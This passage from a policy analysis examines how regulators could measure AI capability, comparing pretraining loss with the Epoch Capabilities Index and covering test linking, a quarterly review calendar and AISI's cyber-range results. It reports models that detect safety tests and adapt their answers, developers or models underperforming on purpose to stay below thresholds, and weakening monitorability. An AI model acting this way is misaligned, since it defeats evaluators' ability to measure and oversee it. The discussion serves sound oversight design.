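Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on December 4. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The first is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks. His evidence, as Faisal and The Rupture Brief report it, combines OpenAI's losses with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

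| Model | Pretraining loss, OpenAI's scale | Index score, Anthropic's internal scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A low loss is decent evidence that a model is capable, but regulators can't reliably rule out capability because a model's loss is higher.

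Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can make its loss look worse without making the finished model weaker. For example, because OpenAI tests on code, a company might leave some code out of pretraining and teach the model to program afterwards. In the comments on Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Zach Stein-Perlman thought developers could easily game perplexity while barely reducing useful abilities. Davidmanheim thought most other plausible metrics would be easier to game, unless a company deliberately sabotaged its results on a known data set. A company facing a legal limit would have a motive to sabotage its results in this way.

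The third drawback is that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives some of the reasoning, which is that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Losses from different companies aren't directly comparable, because each company tests on its own code and splits text into tokens differently. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a passage, and the values of −ln p add up to 90 for each. If one company's software splits the passage into 100 tokens, its model's loss is 0.90. If the other's splits it into 125, its model's loss is 0.72, which appears far closer to the limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per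 word than OpenAI, so Anthropic would reach a common limit first if the limit ignored this difference. Boaz Barak and others replied that the adjustment isn't hard, and they are right, because developers could divide by characters instead of tokens and all use the same text. A regulator could change that text every quarter if developers kept their old models and ran them on the new text too.

Instead of relying on a limit on loss alone, Kaplan would also track three other things. Faisal lists them as a score for the finished model, such as the ECI, direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors embedded in the companies would verify the results for unreleased models. The measures could also support Dario Amodei's proposal that a company wait a set number of days after training a model that advances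 the frontier before using it for AI research.

Kaplan's figures make a convincing case against using loss as the only measure, but Pachocki wrote "perplexity and other measurements" from the start. They mostly disagree about which other measurements matter and who should check them. The Rupture Brief notes that Pachocki's essay doesn't mention outside checks. Kaplan wants outside evaluators and suggests that regulatory scrutiny might deter gaming. Of his three additions, a score for the finished model is the closest to ready. Estimates of research speedup are still rough, as METR's wide range for Anthropic shows. *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss is a far better guide to capability than total compute. A regulator could reasonably use compute to decide who must report, because companies know it in advance. It could also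 treat a sharp fall in loss as an early warning and base the threshold itself on an index.

### How an index puts different tests on one scale

The ECI grew out of the method of Ho and colleagues, which rests on one equation:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. As capability rises further, the score follows an S-shaped logistic curve and flattens near 100%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, scores go from very low to very high over a short range of capability, so the benchmark separates models well but soon saturates.

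C, D and a are not observed directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They adjusted all the unknown values together until the predicted scores came as close as possible to the real ones. The scores cover only about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairs of model and benchmark. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on the same scale, because other models share benchmarks with each of them. To strengthen these connections, the researchers dropped any model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

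The data don't determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. If you add 10 to every capability and every difficulty, each difference C − D stays the same, and so does every predicted score. The predicted scores also stay the same if you double all the capabilities and difficulties and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed one benchmark, WinoGrande, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. For the public index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and may revisit these reference points. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a new version of the index that gives better-justified uncertainty ranges and allows direct comparisons between models.

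Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialized model can get a low ECI and still be very capable in its own field, so a law about biological weapons couldn't rely on a single general index to find a dangerous biology model. Epoch AI also publishes indices for single fields, including one for cyber abilities that draws on many tests outside the general index. A regulator concerned with particular dangers would need several such indices, each with its own threshold.

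The people who assemble an index also influence its results, sometimes unintentionally. Ho and colleagues explain that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, even though the questions stay the same. A company whose models do well on coding tests would benefit from splitting those tests if it wanted a high score, or from keeping them whole if it wanted a low one.

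### Replacing a saturated test

Suppose a regulator uses an index with a threshold of 155. One of its tests has a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.1. A model at 160 scores 95.3% on it and a model at 165 scores 97.1%, which is too close to tell the two models apart reliably. The regulator has a harder test ready but doesn't yet know its difficulty or slope. It runs the new test on three older models, P, Q and R, which already have index scores, and then on a new model, S, which is never run on the old test.

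| Model | Old test | New test | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73.1% | 23.1% | 140 |
| Q | 81.8% | 31.0% | 145 |
| R | 88.1% | 40.1% | 150 |
| S | not taken | 59.9% | to be found |

The calculation is easier with the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), because the equation then becomes a straight line: log-odds = a(C − D). On the new test, P's log-odds are −1.2 and R's are −0.4. They rise by 0.8 over 10 index points, so the slope, a, is 0.08. R is 0.4 / 0.08 = 5 points below the new test's difficulty, which is therefore 155. As a check, the equation predicts a score of 31.0% for a model at 145, which matches Q's score.

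S has log-odds of +0.4, which puts it at 160, 5 points above the new test's difficulty. The threshold also keeps its meaning, since a model at exactly 155 would score 92.4% on the old test and 50% on the new one. The new test separates strong models much better, with models at 160 and 165 scoring 59.9% and 69.0%.

Real scores contain errors, which matter more when few models have taken both tests. Suppose only P and R took both, and R scored 47% on the new test by luck instead of 40.1%. On a 100-question test, chance alone would produce a score that high about one time in ten. The new test would then look easier than it is, with a difficulty of 151.1 and a slope of 0.108, and S would drop from 160 to 154.8. The law would no longer cover S because an older model, possibly from another company, got seven extra questions right by luck. If ten models had taken both tests, five at P's level and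 five at R's, the same lucky score would have lowered S only to 158.7.

If no model has taken both the old and new tests, the regulator can't compare their scores on one scale. It could add 20 points to the new test's difficulty and to the score of every model that took only that test, and the equation would fit just as well. Smaller errors accumulate when revisions are frequent. If a regulator replaces the whole measure every quarter and each link has an independent error of about 2 points, the typical error after a year is 4 points. If the errors all go in the same direction, the total is 8 points, or about half a year of recent growth in the ECI.

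Something like this has already happened to the index behind Kaplan's figures. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes on the research group, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models, mostly from the public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Too few results connect the public and internal data for its scores to be directly comparable with the public ones. The two versions give o1 nearly the same score, 142.5 and 142.3, but they may not agree on newer models, which matter most to a regulator.

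A regulator can limit drift by replacing one or two tests at a time and running each new test alongside the old ones for a quarter or two before it counts. The trial period also helps if, as Ho and colleagues suspect, their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet. That error would push new models' index scores up, and might bring some under the law too early.

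Even in a well-connected index, old scores may shift slightly when results for other models come in, because Epoch AI fits all the data jointly. This helps researchers, since the whole history is always on the best available scale. A regulator would have to keep both the current estimates, for judging trends, and the dated score on which it based each legal decision.

### Whether the points are equal

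Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The equation alone can't establish that. If we relabel the scores 130, 140, 150 and 160 as 1, 2, 4 and 8, doubling the label every ten points, and rewrite the equation to match, every predicted test score stays the same and every model keeps its rank. On the old scale, the step from 150 to 160 equals the step from 140 to 150, but on the new scale it is twice as large. Test scores fit both scales equally well, so no amount of testing can show which one has the "real" intervals. Lewis raised this objection against every existing measure of AI capability.

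Time horizons are a scale of the second kind. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. GPT-5 scores 150 on the ECI and has a time horizon of 214 minutes. If that relationship holds, a model scoring 155 would have a horizon of 428 minutes, and one scoring 160 would have a horizon of 856 minutes. The second 5-point gain would add twice as many minutes as the first.

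The objection matters less than it seems to for a legal threshold, which only sorts models into those above and those below. A threshold of 155 on the first scale is about 5.7 on the second, and converting between them doesn't move any model across the line. A regulator does need the models ranked in the right order, and that depends on the choice of tests.

Rules that use distances between scores are harder to justify. A legislature might require a new risk report whenever a model scores 5 points above its predecessor, raise a threshold by 4 points every quarter, or limit the industry to 10 points of progress a year, which would be one way to write the speed limit that Amodei wants. Each of these rules treats a point as the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Companies could fairly object that a different and equally valid scale would give a different rule. Changes in speed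 are also hard to detect reliably. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two or three months, but when there had been no acceleration it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average.

Regulators can rely less on points by, for example, defining each threshold as the level of a named model, or by publishing next to it the scores that a model at that level should get on familiar tests. Epoch AI already provides curves that convert an ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark. Officials could then debate whether a model that passes half of a set of hacking tasks should face an audit, a question people outside the field can follow. If they later moved the threshold, they would have to name the additional tasks that justified the change.

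### Gaming, and what the defenses cost

Companies now compete for high scores, and some train their models on material that resembles well-known tests. Epoch AI accepts that this can inflate its estimates, and sees some evidence that developers of downloadable models do it more aggressively. Once legal duties depend on a score, companies also have a reason to want a low one. A developer could train a model to fail certain kinds of tasks, or give testers a version with fewer tools and less computing time. Models that recognize a test may also behave differently without any instruction from the company. Comparing official results with advertising is a simple check, because a company that advertises 95% on a coding test will struggle to explain 60% on a similar government test.

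Deliberate underperformance is harder on an index than on a single test. In the earlier example, S could drop from 160 to the threshold of 155 by missing 10 more questions in every 100 on the new test. If the index averaged ten equally informative tests and the developer interfered with only one, S would have to perform on that test like a model at 110 and score about 3%. Anyone comparing predicted and actual scores would notice. To avoid suspicion, the developer would have to lower the results on all ten tests modestly, and could then hardly advertise the model as the best available. Kaplan likewise grants that companies can game the ECI, but considers it harder to game than loss.

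Linking gives companies another way to manipulate scores. A lucky score by an older model lowered S's score in the example, and a company could produce the same effect on purpose by training an older model on the new test and offering it as one of the shared models. Regulators can prevent this by linking with models whose developers released the weights before anyone wrote the new test, since nobody can alter those copies. But if the developers had overtrained these models on the old tests, their index scores would be too high, the new test would look harder than it is, and every new model would get an inflated score. Linking with a mix of models from several companies reduces this risk.

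The most common defense is to keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them, but then the public can't check them for mistakes. Outsiders could find the errors in MMLU only because they could read its questions. A company that scores just above a threshold on a private test would have to trust that the answer key is right. A regulator could publish sample questions and the test's known error rate. It could also let a small outside panel read everything under a duty of secrecy, though the rest of the public would still have to trust the panel.

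Even private questions leak over time, partly because a company's own computers may process them during testing. To limit the damage, a regulator with a 400-question test might replace the oldest 100 questions every quarter, so that no question stays in use for more than a year and 300 carry over to link each version with the next. It could link versions using results on individual questions, which Ho and colleagues couldn't do because many benchmarks publish only average scores. However, outsiders couldn't repeat an official measurement, since each version would exist for only three months. Publishing the 100 retired questions every quarter would let people check them up to a year late, but would also show developers what kind of question to expect.

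A regulator also needs rules for removing a whole test, and should publish them before it knows which companies they will help. Epoch AI calculates an index for a field only if a model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two tests in that field, because scores outside that range carry little information. A regulator could similarly drop a test when the three best models, from at least two companies, all score above 95% of the highest attainable score, or when reviewers find errors in more than 5% of the questions. Errors in MMLU limit honest scores to about 93%, so the first condition would have removed it once the leading models had all passed about 88%, and the second would have removed it sooner.

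Publishing the rules for retiring tests makes the process more transparent, but developers can also use the rules to game it. A company could see which test was close to retirement and train its models on it to force it out, or hold back its best model to keep an easy test in use. Requiring high scores from two companies before a test is retired makes the first tactic harder, and testing unreleased models would largely prevent the second. Keeping the rules secret would stop both, but then outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had dropped a test because it had become too easy or because an influential company did badly on it.

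## One review from start to finish in thirteen weeks

In the thirteen weeks of a quarter, a regulator can run existing tests on the newest models and decide whether to change a measure or threshold, but it usually can't also build a new test. The calendar below is an example for a review of about five models on about ten tests, by a regulator that already has the staff and computing power. In the third step, "elicit" means to get a model to show its full ability by giving it suitable prompts, tools and computing time.

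| Step | Weeks | Result | What can go on at the same time | Most likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the list | 1 | Models, tests, number of runs and scoring rules | Requests for access | Arguments over which version of a model counts |
| Obtain access | 1–4 | Working access to each model, without safeguards where a test requires that | Trial runs on an older model | Talks about security, especially for unreleased models |
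| Elicit and run | 5–7 | Scores and complete logs | All models and tests, given enough computing power | Equipment failures; tools that don't suit a new model |
| Check the results | 7–8 | Corrected scores with uncertainty ranges | Later runs, while staff read the first logs | Repeat runs after a setup error |
| Consult experts and developers | 9–10 | Written comments and corrections | Drafting the decision | Disputes over scores; trade secrets |
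| Decide | 11 | A decision with reasons, even if nothing changes | Preparing the public report | A late correction |
| Publish | 12–13 | The decision, the scores and a record of the work | Planning the next quarter's list | Removing confidential or dangerous details |

Seven weeks pass between the first run and the decision, longer than the one month assumed for L in the earlier estimate of how old a measure gets. With three months between reviews and another month before a decision binds developers, the evidence behind a measure would be up to 5.6 months old. At the newest doubling time, the best time horizon would become 2.9 times as long in that time. The UK's AISI needed only three weeks for GPT-6.2 Astra, but it had no legal decision to make and was reporting on only one company's models.

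### Before the first run

In week 1 the team decides which models to test, which tests to use, how many times to run each one, and how to combine the runs into one score. It should settle the scoring rule before anyone has seen a result, because the rule can determine whether a legal duty applies. For example, an attack on The Last Ones, AISI's earlier simulated network, takes 32 steps. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 22 steps in its best run, 11 in its worst and 15.6 on average. A legal threshold of 20 steps would cover the model if it were scored on its best run, but not if it were scored on its average.

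The best run is a better guide to danger than the average, because an attacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds in 30% of runs has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, if the tries are independent. The average depends less on luck, so it is better for comparing quarters.

The rules also have to cover runs that never finish. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had completed 11 runs on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, when an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the 12th. The success rate is 100% if the lost run is left out and 92% if it counts as a failure. The difference did not matter in this case, but with a model close to a threshold, officials could pick whichever figure they preferred unless they had already agreed to repeat any run stopped by a technical fault.

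Each entry on the list should identify one exact version of a model, because companies keep changing their models before and after launch. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* compares two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier one completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10. Luck could explain that gap, since two sets of ten runs would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time even if both checkpoints had a true success rate of 45%. But the newer checkpoint also broke into Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had done so. A report that gave only the name "Mythos Preview" would leave readers unsure which result to use.

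Access takes longest to arrange when the team needs a model without its safeguards. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester who left the safeguards on might therefore rate the newer model as worse at hacking. AISI tested the models with safeguards off, so its results describe what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do. A regulator may need both kinds of result if its rules cover public use as well as ability.

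While the lawyers negotiate, the testers can run every test on an older model whose scores they already know. If the new scores differ from the known ones, the testers have a month to find out why.

### Running the tests

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a useful case because it documents both the design and the faults. The test range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the security design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but AISI didn't plant one in Zero Energy.

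*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a network with three separate groups of Windows computers and accounts, for corporate, management and research work. Each model started on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no account on it. Its goal was to recover the password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the research group's main administrator. AISI gave no further guidance. The models formed hypotheses about the defenses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

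Across GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successful runs, the medians were 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. For GPT-6 Astra, they were 42.6 hours and $429. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Twelve runs are enough for a result this clear. With 12 successes out of 12, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is above 78%. Three out of three would only have shown that it was above 37%. Results in the middle of the range need more runs. If a model succeeds about half the time, 12 runs leave a standard error of 14 percentage points, and the team needs 25 runs to bring it down to 10.

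Twelve runs of 15.4 hours each would take almost eight days if done one after another. AISI finished within four days, so it presumably did several runs at once. At GPT-6 Astra's slower pace, 12 consecutive runs would take three weeks, the entire testing period in the calendar. Model usage for the 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra probably cost around $2,000, so time was a tighter constraint than money for this test.

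All three models tested on Zero Energy came from OpenAI. AISI expects to test other companies' models later. That is reasonable for a research institute, but a regulator couldn't set a threshold fairly without knowing which side of it Anthropic's and Google's models fall on. The regulator would have to test all three companies' models in the same quarter on the same version of the network.

### How a run goes wrong

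Weak elicitation, often because of a small computing budget, makes a model look less able than it is. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley) quotes an AISI analysis from July 2026, which found that the trend in cyber abilities was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. A 60% steeper trend would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. Testers with too small a budget therefore underestimate the speed of progress as well as the current level.

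The tools around a model also affect its score. AISI acknowledged that its tests may slightly underestimate models with downloadable weights because it had not tuned the tests for them, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI thought that results could improve even on Zero Energy with better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it. Testers can check for weak elicitation by repeating a few tasks with twice the budget. If the score rises noticeably, the first budget was too small. Other signs are logs that show the model giving up early or repeatedly misusing a tool, and a developer's score far higher than the regulator's.

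Setup errors can raise or lower a score. On Zero Energy, a mistake in the router's configuration let a model send traffic that appeared to come from inside the network, so it could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. The result still shows that the models could defeat hardened internal systems, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the shortcut didn't make the task easy. But the result is weaker evidence that the models could have broken in from outside.

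A regulator in this position should repair the router and run the model again. At GPT-6.2 Astra's speed, 12 more runs would take a few days, which is the main reason the calendar includes most of two weeks for checking. A fault that makes a test too hard is easier to spot than one that makes it too easy, because every model fails at the same point. Testers normally notice the second kind when a model takes a route the designers never intended. Zero Energy had no intended route, so that sign is little help there, and someone has to read the logs and check whether each step would have worked on a real network.

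AISI also made some deliberate simplifications, which the report should note but which don't require repeating the test. It turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well on the simulated computers. The range had automatic protection but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack. Its software had no patches from September 2026 or later, and unlike most companies' networks, it used no cloud services.

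Contaminated questions, meaning questions that were in a model's training data, inflate its score. Contamination may have affected OpenAI's results on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on the original test and 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws discovered in the previous three months. Contamination could explain some of this gap, since descriptions of older flaws have had longer to reach the training data, but the newer flaws could also be harder to exploit.

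Testing an older model can help separate the two explanations if its training ended before either set of questions appeared. Suppose a new model scores 90% on the old questions and 60% on the fresh ones, while the older model scores 50% and 45%. The older model can't have seen any of the questions, so its drop of 5 points is a rough estimate of how much harder the fresh ones are. The remaining 25 points of the new model's drop are probably due to contamination.

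The last problem is that models may suspect a test. OpenAI reports that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). This makes the results hard to check, though not necessarily false, since a model can notice a test and still act as it otherwise would. The obvious check is to compare runs in which the model suspected a test with runs in which it didn't, but if it suspected one in 95% of 400 runs, only 20 would be left in the second group.

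The problem extends beyond one company or country. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost no awareness of testing to near the level of US models.

If a model suspects it is being tested, that mainly casts doubt on low capability scores. A model that recovers the administrator's password hash can do so whatever it suspected about the network, but one that fails may be unable to do the task or may be holding back. Testers should therefore spend most of their time on models that score just below a threshold or worse than their predecessors.

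Reading a model's written reasoning helps for now, but it may not for long. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. To make tests harder for models to recognize, AIAIAI.FYI recommends realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal a test. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, and has auditing agents search for misbehavior. A regulator could ask for records of this monitoring and auditing and compare them with its own results, although it would depend on the company to keep them honestly.

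### Consulting, deciding and publishing

In weeks 9 and 10, the regulator sends each developer the scores for its model and as much of the logs as it can share without revealing private questions. Ten working days should be enough for a company to report errors such as a broken tool or the wrong version of its model. Comments on where the threshold should be belong in a separate, slower process.

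Outside experts are most useful when different tests disagree. Irregular, a security company, also tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI on three sets of hacking tasks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one set, FrontierCyber (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had no successes. Both tests show a large improvement, but a regulator that had seen only the Zero Energy results might think GPT-6 Astra could now break into almost anything. Because a Zero Energy run either succeeds or fails as a whole, a moderate gain in ability can take a model from failing every run to succeeding in every run. FrontierCyber groups its challenges by predicted difficulty, so its results better show how much the model still can't do.

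In most quarters, officials will probably decide in week 11 to keep the threshold and replace one or two tests. They should still write down their reasons, because a company just above the threshold will want to know why they kept it.

AISI's quick and candid publication is a good model for the last step. The US government has been much less open about its voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported in August that the White House had not disclosed the document, the testing metrics, or the date companies would start using it. The administration later declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. There can be good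 security reasons to withhold test questions, but withholding the metrics would be hard to defend in a system with legal thresholds, because developers couldn't tell whether a rule applied to them.

### When the review needs a new test

Everything so far depends on having tests ready. Rescoring new models on an existing test takes days or weeks, and a good test can serve for years. AISI has used a set of 95 short hacking challenges since 2023. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the set's hardest tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The set was still difficult enough to use in spring 2026, although it couldn't rank the two best models.

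Building a new test takes longer:

| Test | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy | 5 months | Designing, building and securing the network |
| METR's November task set | At most about 10 months | From the release of the previous set to the release of the new one |
| DualChem | At most about 20 months | From the start of a partnership to its first published test |

DualChem is a chemistry benchmark from Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data, and the US center at NIST now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The two organizations announced their partnership in February 2025 and published the benchmark on October 28, 2026. The work on DualChem may have taken much less time than the period between those dates.

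FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how the benchmark was built and used. Experts put together 600 questions about dual-use chemistry (knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses), and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Scale then scored roughly 30 models. Accuracy was generally about 50%, though the best models reached about 67%. Models often answered a question even when they identified a possible harmful use, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

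A regulator should therefore keep the benchmark's two measures separate. Accuracy measures capability, while willingness to answer depends on the developer's safeguards and can change with the next update. The best models score 67% on accuracy, which leaves room for improvement for some time. With 600 questions, the standard error is about 2 points, so two models near the top must differ by roughly 5 points before the regulator can confidently rank them. Scale has kept the questions private.

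NIST is also preparing tests before they are needed. Its AI Technology Evaluation, introduced in July 2026, will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A shared platform like this could save a review team much of the work in weeks 1 to 4, because the data and scoring would already be in place. It won't yet help with the most urgent measures, because the first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*), and only genomics is close to the dangers that current AI laws single out.

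Refreshing a test is a middle option that can fit into a quarter. The rebuilt ExploitBench kept the same kind of task but used software flaws from the latest three months. This works in fields such as software security, where new problems with known answers keep appearing. It is much harder in chemistry, where experts have to write and review each question. A regulator should therefore expect to refresh its cyber tests every quarter and to start preparing replacements for its other tests at least two or three quarters ahead.

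### What AI agents can speed up

Scoring is the easiest part to automate. Putting DualChem's 600 questions to 30 models produces 18,000 answers. An expert who needs five minutes per answer would take 1,500 hours to mark them, or about nine months of full-time work. AI graders could do it in a day or so. Experts could then re-mark 300 randomly chosen answers in 25 hours, and if they found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that the graders' error rate is below about 1%.

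But this sample would include only about ten answers per model, too few to reveal a grader that misjudges one company's style of writing. For any model near a threshold, the experts should check a few hundred answers separately. The regulator should also avoid graders from the company under review. It could use graders from two other developers and have a person review the answers on which they disagree. For private questions, it needs graders that run on its own computers, or the questions will pass through the companies' systems.

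Agents can also look for setup errors. In a two-week sprint, AISI staff had several leading models search a staging copy of AISI's research platform for misconfigurations. They found and fixed several real problems, including a previously unknown one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. A similar search of Zero Energy might have caught the router error before the first run. People still have to confirm what the agents report, and a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the setup is sound.

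The gain in building new tests is likely to be smaller. Zero Energy took about 22 weeks. If half of that was construction and agents could cut construction by three quarters, the total would still be about 14 weeks, which is longer than a quarter. The design, security review and trial runs would take as long as before. Agents that write questions also introduce new errors. They may reproduce published problems that every model has already seen, or favor the kind of problem that their own model family solves well. Experts would have to check for both, which would use up some of the time saved.

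Agents that run tests need supervision. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) mentions that an AI system did not behave as intended during the institute's own testing. An agent that can start runs should not be able to alter scores or delete logs, and its network should not connect to the internet unless the test requires it.

### The record for the next team

The next quarter's team will test different models and may include different people. To repeat the work, it will need the prompts, the software, an image of the test network, the complete logs and a short record that explains these files. The right-hand column shows what that record would contain for the main case above.

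| Entry | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact pre-release version, with cyber safeguards off |
| Test | The version of the network, with no patches from September 2026 or later, Credential Guard off and no security staff |
| Start and goal | A computer with network access but no account; recover the administrator's password hash |
| Elicitation | The prompt, the tools and the limits on tokens and time; median use of 73.1 million tokens in 15.4 hours |
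| Runs | November 10 to 13; 12 runs, all successful; the reason for any interruption |
| Reference model | GPT-5.6 Sol, with no successes |
| Known faults | The router error, and which runs made use of it |
| Suspicion | How often the model's reasoning mentioned a possible test |
| Decision | The scoring rule from week 1, the outcome, the reasons and the officials responsible |

The new team should begin by running the reference model again. Companies withdraw old models, so at least one reference model should have downloadable weights, which let the regulator keep its own copy. That model should also succeed some of the time, because if it always fails, the team can't tell when a test has become harder. If the reference model succeeded in 5 of 12 runs last quarter and now succeeds in 11 of 12, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the team should find out what changed in the network or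 the tools before it tests anything new.

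## Staff, money, computing power and access to models

The thirteen-week calendar assumes that the regulator already has testers, computing power and access to every model on its list. The UK institute comes closest to having all three, but it depends on companies' cooperation for access, whereas the European Commission can demand it. The US center has only a fraction of the UK institute's funding.

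### The existing bodies

| Body | Money and staff | Job | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million in 2025–26, then £60 million a year to 2029–30; more than 100 technical staff | Tests models, researches safeguards, advises government | Before release, by agreement with companies |
| US center at NIST | About $15 million in fiscal 2026; $27 million requested for 2027 | Tests models for national security risks, helps develop voluntary standards | By voluntary agreement |
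| EU AI Office | More than 140 staff planned at its launch in 2024, for all its work on AI | Enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Can demand it, including source code |
| California's Office of Emergency Services and Department of Justice | 1,914 and 6,093 positions, for all their work | Receive reports; sue for penalties | None under SB 53 |

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which houses the UK's AISI, describes the institute's flat £60 million a year as funding to maintain current operations (DSIT, 2025). With 2% inflation, the final year's budget would buy about 6% less than the first year's. AISI also has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion, which few testers elsewhere can match.

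The US center runs unclassified evaluations that focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and a government technology fund lent it another $10 million over two years. IFP bases its figure of about $15 million on these two sums. An Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), counts only the $10 million from Congress, which it puts at about an eighth of the UK institute's budget.

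When the European Commission set up the AI Office in May 2024, it planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists, so far fewer of them can test a model. The office has a legal advantage over the other bodies because, since August 2026, the AI Act has let the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it.

California's totals, from the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), are almost no guide to its AI work, because the two agencies also handle 911 calls, disaster relief and firearms records. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that SB 53 leaves companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and relies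 on government bodies to verify the disclosures. The report concludes that California will have to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Until it does, officials can check a company's documents for gaps and contradictions, but can't check whether a reported score is right.

The report also identifies choices that will shape the law for years, including which companies it should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The choice of companies depends directly on the capability measure. California has begun to acquire some expertise, since one of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 also set up a consortium to design CalCompute, which the California Legislature describes as a public cloud platform for AI research. CalCompute might one day supply computing power for tests, although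 that is not its intended purpose.

### What $84 million would buy

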